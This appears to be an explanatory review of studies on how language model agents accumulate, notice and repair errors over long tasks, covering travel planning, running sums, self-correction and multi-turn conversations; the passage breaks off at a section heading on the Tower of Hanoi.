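*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of such problems, with 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. An agent had to search for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then produce a plan that met the traveller's requirements and followed common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. To make the task harder, Xie and colleagues based each budget on the cost of a plan that a person had made. People took an average of 12 minutes per plan. GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, and the other models succeeded on none.

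Later models did better, but the largest gains came from changing the method. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of travel-planning problems when it received all the travel information it needed in advance. An earlier system that checked o1-preview's plans and returned the errors had reached 65%.

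Hao and colleagues instead had the language model describe the problem and left the search for a plan to a solver. A solver is a program that looks for values meeting all of a set of conditions, or proves that there are none. For a five-day trip to two cities, the language model first writes in plain English that the first journey is on the first day, the last is on the last day and the other is in between. It then turns this into code:

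$$t_1 = 0, \qquad t_3 = 4, \qquad t_1 < t_2 < t_3$$

where $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are the days of the three journeys, counting from 0. It adds the other requirements in the same way, including the budget. The solver then considers them all together, so it never has to commit to a hotel before checking whether the rest of the trip can work.

This system solved 93.9% of the test requests, using language models from 2023 and early 2024. If no plan can meet all the requirements, the solver identifies the ones that conflict, and the model can suggest a change, such as a larger budget. Hao and colleagues gave the system some advantages over the original agents by providing three worked examples of travel problems and adjusting its instructions using others. But in four other kinds of problem, it found the best solution 89% of the time on average without worked examples from them.

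*TriFlow* (2025) reached a similar score, 91.1% on a smaller set of TravelPlanner requests, with GPT-4o in a system that gathers information, drafts a plan and then refines it up to eight times. Fairly old models could therefore produce workable plans for most of these requests when used in the right system. In Hao and colleagues' version, the models mainly had to state the requirements correctly, which they did far more reliably than they could find a plan that met them all.

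Recent agents have improved at planning without a dedicated solver. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 533 travel requests in a simulated booking system. A plan had to pass every applicable check, including whether the flights and hotels existed, the journeys were possible in the time available and the total cost was within budget. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 46.2% of requests, while the median agent succeeded on 6.6%. For each request, people had verified a plan that passed all the checks, so a perfect score was possible.

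GPT-5.6 mainly struggled to meet needs that travellers hadn't stated. It met these in 46.3% of the requests where they applied, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. Weaker agents had much more trouble making the parts of a plan fit together. The share of plans with same-day journeys that the traveller couldn't make in time ranged from 13.3% for the best agent to 93.8% for the worst.

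TREK defines travellers' needs using a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, such as families with children or disabled people. A sensible plan might fail because it meets a need in a way that isn't on the list. But agents have to infer some needs, and a solver can't do that for them. If the model leaves out a wheelchair user's need for step-free access, the solver may return a plan that meets every stated condition but books a hotel the traveller can't enter.

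## Keeping a running total: how small errors add up

An agent can have a good travel plan and still overspend because it subtracts one booking incorrectly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They suspected that people often blame poor reasoning for mistakes in execution, including in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a later section covers. To test this, they designed a task that requires no planning.

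The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a total that starts at zero. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32:

| Turn | Words | Change | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | +57 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −96 | −39 |

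The user's words provide the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs. For each word, the model only has to look up a number and add it to the running total.

Step accuracy is the share of these steps a model carries out correctly, starting from its previous total, right or wrong. If it wrote 67 after the first turn and −29 after the second, both totals would be wrong, but it would have made only one mistake. Task accuracy is stricter, because it counts only runs with no mistakes so far.

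### The compounding rule

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability $p^2$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, we set $p^t = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation works when $p$ is close to 1. It shows that making a tenth as many mistakes allows tasks about ten times as long:

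| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Under this rule, even a 1% error rate ruins most long tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy also have large effects. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single questions, but it makes the model useful for much longer tasks. As step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, the 50% length doubles each time, from 1 step to 32. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so a short test can make progress look as if it is slowing down when it isn't.

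The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how hard those small gains are to achieve. Each doubling requires roughly halving the error rate, and raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.95% may take as much work as raising it from 98% to 99%.

The rule also assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed to fail at long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

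*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that tokens aren't all equally risky. It proposes that most mistakes occur at a small number of key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the others. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are key and have a 1% error rate, and the model practically never gets the others wrong, the whole text is correct 82% of the time. With a 1% error rate for every token, the figure would be 0.004%. This is a good reason not to apply the compounding rule to every word a model writes. It is less help with a running total, where a mistake in any step makes the total wrong.

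### Accuracy falls during the run

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer immediately, without thinking tokens. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce the same result. However, the models started well above that, and their accuracy on individual turns then fell as the run went on. The assumption of constant accuracy was therefore wrong. (Some of the mistakes weren't arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues also counted answers in the wrong format, which they report in roughly a tenth of samples, and more for Qwen3-8B because it kept writing out the sum where only the answer belonged.)

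The models had trouble mainly with updating a total while also doing something else. When they only had to look up values, or only had to add two unrelated numbers, they were almost always right, even over many turns. When they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number.

Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires hardly any knowledge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain several circuits for the same calculation, which would let them average out errors. They tried to imitate this by having Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and taking the most common answer, but it helped only slightly. Voting should have removed most random mistakes, so the model probably tended to repeat the same mistake.

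### Correct and false histories

The decline has two obvious explanations, which occur together in a normal run. The conversation gets longer, which can lower accuracy by itself, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier mistakes by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones they had prepared. In one version, all the earlier answers were correct, so any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the conversation. In other versions, they made a growing share of the answers wrong but kept the length the same, so any further loss at turn 100 had to be caused by the wrong answers.

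Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, because the model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

Model size made a big difference to only one of these problems. When the history was correct, larger models did better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When the history contained wrong answers, even these three became much less accurate.

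Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context. The next sum is therefore likely to be correct after a series of correct sums and wrong after a series of wrong ones. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the context, which helps when the examples in a prompt are good and hurts when they are bad. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits Hu and Lewis's N-back result, where filling Gemma 2's history with answers to the wrong task made the model more likely to keep doing that task.

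Self-conditioning differs from carrying a wrong number forward, as the travel agent would after noting a balance of 1,495 euros instead of 1,395. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, produced a carried-forward error in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model had to process 400 records and number them in order, among other tasks. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so the mistake persisted but didn't lead to new ones.

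Serval attributes the difference between the counter and the running sum to the difficulty of the steps, because adding one is much easier than looking up a value and adding a two-digit number. Even so, the model lost count in every run when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. Repeating the true count before each record brought the model back to the correct count within two steps of the planted error.

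### Why thinking models escaped

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers and may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The software also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the models started each turn afresh. When the researchers read the thinking tokens, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably the models added up all the words again, which they could do because the words were still in the conversation.

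Writing out the steps wasn't enough by itself. Gemma 3 models, which reason step by step only when told to, still did worse after a history of mistakes. The history in that test also contained faulty reasoning, because the models stopped reasoning when their earlier turns included none.

Asking the models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the latest total includes everything that came before, but it would be a bad idea for planning a trip where the refund rule appeared 50 turns earlier.

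Deleting earlier reasoning can also severely reduce accuracy. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a short digital fingerprint. This takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to carry four large numbers from call to call without error. When the model could see its earlier reasoning, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Without it, the model usually failed early. Moving the same reasoning into the visible replies didn't help, so having the text somewhere in the context wasn't enough. The model may have depended on the format its developers used in training.

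Pai and Xian present their result as evidence that a model can complete long chains of dependent steps, but it is also consistent with the compounding rule. At 99% step accuracy, 14% of runs would succeed, and at 99.75% about 62% would, which matches the 21 successes among the 34 runs that produced an answer. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

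Thinking doesn't protect models from every wrong answer in the context either. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem along with a wrong answer, which came from either the user or the model's own earlier reply. They report that performance dropped by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding problems for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini could use up to 2,048 thinking tokens. The models in this test could simply repeat the wrong answer, whereas each turn of the running sum has a different answer. Training can make models more resistant. Small models that Nam and colleagues trained on conversations with planted mistakes did 43% to 60% better in such conversations than models trained the same way without the mistakes.

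### Thousands of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With thinking tokens, models could handle far more. The last column is calculated here from the compounding rule:

| Model | Words added at 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
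|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude's, but the implied difference in step accuracy is only 0.04 percentage points, which a test of single additions would almost certainly miss. The implied figures count only errors that remained in the final answer, because a thinking model can correct errors before replying.

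A network with a fixed number of layers can also, in theory, add a list of numbers of any length in parallel, because this problem is in the complexity class TC⁰. A future model could therefore do very well on this test without getting better at carrying out steps in sequence.

To guard against this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices (grids of four numbers) and asked for their product, which is probably much harder to compute with a fixed number of layers. The results were similar. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and with thinking tokens the models could multiply many more. A model could still take the shortcut in the version with one word per turn, which Sinha and colleagues consider safe because the words arrive one at a time. By turn 100, all 100 words are in the context, and the model could add them together instead of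 updating its last total.

There seem to be no published scores on this test for models newer than 2025. A blog post, *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025), reports a rerun of the original code with 500 steps spread over many turns and thinking turned on. The small open model GLM-4 32B scored 93%, ahead of Grok 4 Fast with 75% and gpt-oss-120b with 49%. This ranking is a reason not to treat the running sum as a measure of general ability.

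### Do agents behave this way?

To look for self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues searched failed agent runs that other researchers had already annotated for cases in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require tools and web searches, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge each case. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't produce a better option, in which case removing the mistake from its history wouldn't help.

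Other studies have found that errors cluster. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions with follow-ups, GPT-5 answered incorrectly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer, but 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a patient with a difficult condition is likely to ask several difficult questions in a row.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, controlled for difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data covered 22 models and 108 tasks involving software such as calendars and spreadsheets. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After an agent used a non-canonical tool, its next tool was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical too. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but using an unusual tool isn't necessarily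 a mistake, and agents often call the same tool several times in a row, which would produce the same pattern.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses. The most common problem in long sessions was that an error carried forward, so the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. This resembles Serval's counter more than self-conditioning, and it needs a different remedy. Making each step more reliable prevents new errors but doesn't correct one already in the data.

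Planning also matters more in real tasks than in the running sum. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, a growing share of failures involved bad plans or forgotten information, such as a constraint the agent no longer followed. Sinha and colleagues deliberately removed planning from their task, so their results show that execution can fail by itself, but not how often it is the main cause of failure.

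### When mistakes can be repaired

The compounding rule's other assumption, that models never correct a mistake, is also false for most real work. A programmer can fix a bug, and a traveller can cancel a hotel booking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much repair could matter. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error. After an error, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into a permanent failure. If the agent never repairs anything, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without a permanent failure. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%, even though it makes mistakes just as often while on track.

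The numbers above are invented for illustration. A later section covers how the risk of failure changes during real agent tasks. Wang and colleagues also used Claude to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Still, many of the failures seem to have been avoidable with information already in the run.

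Self-conditioning suggests a different remedy, which is to delete the mistakes from the history. That works for a running sum, where a mistake exists only in the text. But an agent's mistakes can also change files, bookings or databases, and editing the history doesn't undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models took over 319 unfinished tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value. Pakhomov and colleagues then measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the end:

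| What the model saw | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The original history and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| A false history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The model saw the correct value in both of the last two cases. The results probably differed because the false history made the entry look finished, so the model didn't go back to it. The note may also have worked better partly because it came from the user. The experiment didn't separate that effect from the effect of the note being true.

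In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the history and the database. When a change to the database had gone through, the success rate was 49% if a message confirmed the change and 38% if the message said it had failed. When the change hadn't gone through, the false confirmation lowered the success rate from 45% to 28%.

Correcting the balance in the travel agent's notes from 1,495 to 1,395 euros is enough if the agent hasn't spent anything since the mistake. If it has already booked a hotel that the traveller can't afford, it also needs a record of that booking so that it can cancel it.

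## Correcting mistakes: what happens when a model is told where it went wrong

To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, fix it, and keep the fix in place while the rest of the work changes.

Suppose after the dinner moves to 5 June, the new bookings come to 1,830 euros, which is 30 over budget. The agent adds up the prices, notices the excess and traces it to a 75-euro express from Vienna to Berlin on 4 June, which it replaces with a 45-euro train. The total is now within budget, but the cheaper train leaves on the evening of 5 June, so the traveller will miss her dinner and has no hotel in Vienna for the extra night. Checking the total again won't reveal either problem.

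### Noticing and locating

By 2023, several papers had reported that simply asking a model to check its work produced large gains on reasoning problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

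Huang and colleagues removed this help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, without learning whether it had been right:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
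| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column probably overstates how much feedback helps on the common-sense questions. They are multiple choice, so a model told that its answer is wrong has fewer options left to guess from.

Huang and colleagues tried three different review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer. This makes it less likely that reviewing fails only because asking a model to look for problems suggests to it that there are some. They also attributed an earlier study's gain on a writing task with many constraints to its review prompt, which described the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. With the full requirements in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1.

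These results don't show whether the models failed to find their mistakes or failed to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. On four of the five tasks, people without special expertise did the labelling, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

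Checking each step separately helped find mistakes but caused more false alarms, because the chance of a false alarm compounds with each check. If each check wrongly reports a mistake 5% of the time, a correct 12-step solution will pass every check only 54% of the time.

GPT-4 is now very old, but later models had the same weakness for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

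### Repairing one answer and breaking another

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a wrong answer when given the location of its mistake. They removed the wrong step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Starting again from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped.

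Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct mistakes once they know where they are. That seems to overstate the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. However, the model was told only where the mistake was, not what was wrong with it, and it had no second chance if it made another mistake later.

The repairs also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. (A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.) Whether repair is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its original accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that it fixes and $b$ is the share of right answers that it breaks, then its new accuracy is

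$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)r$$

This is an improvement only if $a$ is below $r/(r+b)$. On problems about shuffled objects, $r$ was 43.9% and $b$ was 6.7%, so the break-even point is about 87%. A model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The exact break-even point is uncertain because each task had only 45 right answers, and the 6.7% is three of them.

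The same formula helps explain why GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell when it reviewed its answers. A model with 95.5% accuracy has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so to avoid losing accuracy it would have to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong.

### The same mistake in someone else's text

A model may also fail to correct a mistake in its own reply, even when it can correct the same mistake in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical mistakes in one or the other. In one example, which asked for 1 + 1, the model replied that the answer was 2 when the user's message contained "The answer is 3", but ended its turn without a correction when those words were already in its own reply.

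Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time in one case and 21% in the other has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't think before answering, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

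Tsui attributes this to training data. In several common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

Several experiments support this explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with thinking turned on. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of the test was about mathematics, but more than 98% of these examples weren't, so the model seems to have learned a general habit rather than new facts.

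Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Many of them are trained with reinforcement learning, which can reward an attempt that goes wrong and recovers as much as a flawless one. Their performance is the main evidence against treating Huang and colleagues' result as a permanent limit, and it also fits the finding that Qwen3's thinking models didn't self-condition.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. Every answer in it contains a mistake, so it can't measure how many right answers the word "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. Tsui also planted most of the mistakes. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real mistakes when these were presented as someone else's. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

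### Ten rounds of good feedback

Feedback from a person can give a model information it lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed responses from realistic data resolved the problem 70% of the time without the user's feedback and 89% with it. A small model's success rate rose from 26% to 53%. Part of this gain comes from learning what the user wanted, because the score depends on fixing the specific problem the user raised.

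*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much good feedback can improve a model's accuracy. Whenever the model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the software hid the final answer from the model being tested. That model could try again up to ten times. The study then compared its final accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it used all the sound feedback.

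Detailed feedback worked much better than telling the model only that it was wrong. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, to 73.3%. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and no model reached its target. The best models were still 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

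The feedback was sometimes poor, so Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the remaining errors by cause. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to "feedback resistance", meaning the model didn't correctly use clear, accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample. The word "resistance" may be misleading because the category could include cases in which the model tried to follow the feedback but couldn't.

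The multiple-choice results are harder to explain this way. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, but models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of this resistance but mostly ruled out possible explanations. Models that were more confident in their first answer weren't more resistant. Neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps made a consistent difference, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random hardly helped by itself. Also generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Self-conditioning may also have contributed, since each new prompt included all the earlier wrong answers.

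### A task that arrives in pieces

In ordinary conversation, a model's early answer can be wrong just because the user hasn't finished explaining. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. (He needs five hours.)

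Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The tasks included mathematics, programming, database queries and summaries. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction all at once. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction accounted for little of the drop. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, lost about as much as the other models.

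Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. Aptitude is therefore roughly how well the model does when things go well, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average.

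This split overstates how well the models' ability holds up. On the four of six tasks where answers are either right or wrong, a problem that a model solves in only two of ten runs counts as fully within its aptitude. The practical conclusion still holds, because models often failed at problems that they could solve in another run. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't solve this. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when it received the whole instruction at once.

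### Why early guesses persist

When a detail is missing, a model often makes one up and gives a complete answer. The user's later messages may contradict the invented detail, but the answer stays in the context, and the model tends to build on it instead of starting over. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 31% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when they waited until the last fifth.

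The answers also showed traces of earlier attempts. They grew longer with each version, and even correct programs were 27% longer than those that models wrote from a complete instruction.

These are correlations, and the instructions that lead a model to guess early may also be harder in other ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a model's replies more directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

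On tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. Overall accuracy rose from about 69% to 75%. Replacing the replies with neutral text of the same length worked just as well in a smaller sample, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

Earlier replies can also be useful. Removing them helped most when the model had to write commands for other software, but it made programming worse. Across all six tasks, removing every reply raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered the same five models' scores by an average of about 0.19, so removing the replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

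Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of the improvements were probably due to chance, since each conversation had about six replies to try. When the researchers repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

The experiment is also one of the few recent tests of this problem. When the instruction arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, a modest improvement on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that lost 0.193. However, Li and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for thinking, so the newer models might do better in normal use.

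### Starting a new conversation

If the old conversation is part of the problem, repeating the instructions at the end of it should help less than putting them in a new one. Laban and colleagues' results for four of the tasks allow this comparison:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
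| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the conversation began with a list of all the pieces, but 76.6 when the same list came at the end of a long conversation. The model had the same information in both cases, so the earlier messages and replies lowered its score by about 14 points.

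Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that models do badly because they misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lack the ability to do the task, and report that a method based on this idea greatly reduces the loss. The high scores with a single message support their view that the models are capable enough. But misunderstood intentions can't easily account for all of the 14 points, because by the end the user had stated everything.

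Laban's team later tested newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a loss relative to giving the model all the pieces in one message, while the 39% was relative to giving it the original instruction. Measured the newer way, the 2025 loss would have been about 36%.

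The researchers advise starting a new conversation when one goes wrong. The user can first ask the model to summarise all the requests so far, then paste the summary into the new conversation. The summary is worth checking, because it might include one of the model's guesses as if the user had asked for it. An agent's summary also has to list any bookings the agent has made and files it has changed.

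### What a test result adds

A coding agent can often get feedback without waiting for a person by running the program. Tyen and colleagues list errors from running code among the sources of outside feedback that earlier correction systems used. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and the error message often points to the line where the program stopped. After the repair, the agent can rerun all the tests to see whether it has broken anything else.

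This makes correction much safer than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. An agent that keeps a change only if every old test still passes will rarely break working code that the tests cover, so $b$ in the formula above is close to zero. Even a model that fixes only a fifth of its mistakes per attempt then benefits from trying again, although Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the gains will shrink after a few rounds.

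The tests have to check the right things, though, and their results have to be accurate, unlike the false confirmations in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. In the trip example, a program that checked only the total cost would approve the 45-euro train. If it also compared the arrival time with the time of the dinner and checked that there was a hotel for every night, it would reject that train before the agent paid for it.

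## Tower of Hanoi and computer-checked proofs: dividing long tasks into checked steps

A program that checks a whole trip can reject it, but the agent still has to work out which booking is wrong. If the agent could check each step as it went, it would catch mistakes before they affected later steps. This only works if the task divides into steps that can be checked, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle divides about as neatly as any task can.

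The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third, then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

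$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work. The last column uses the compounding rule for a solver that gets 99% of its moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 |

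### The Apple experiment

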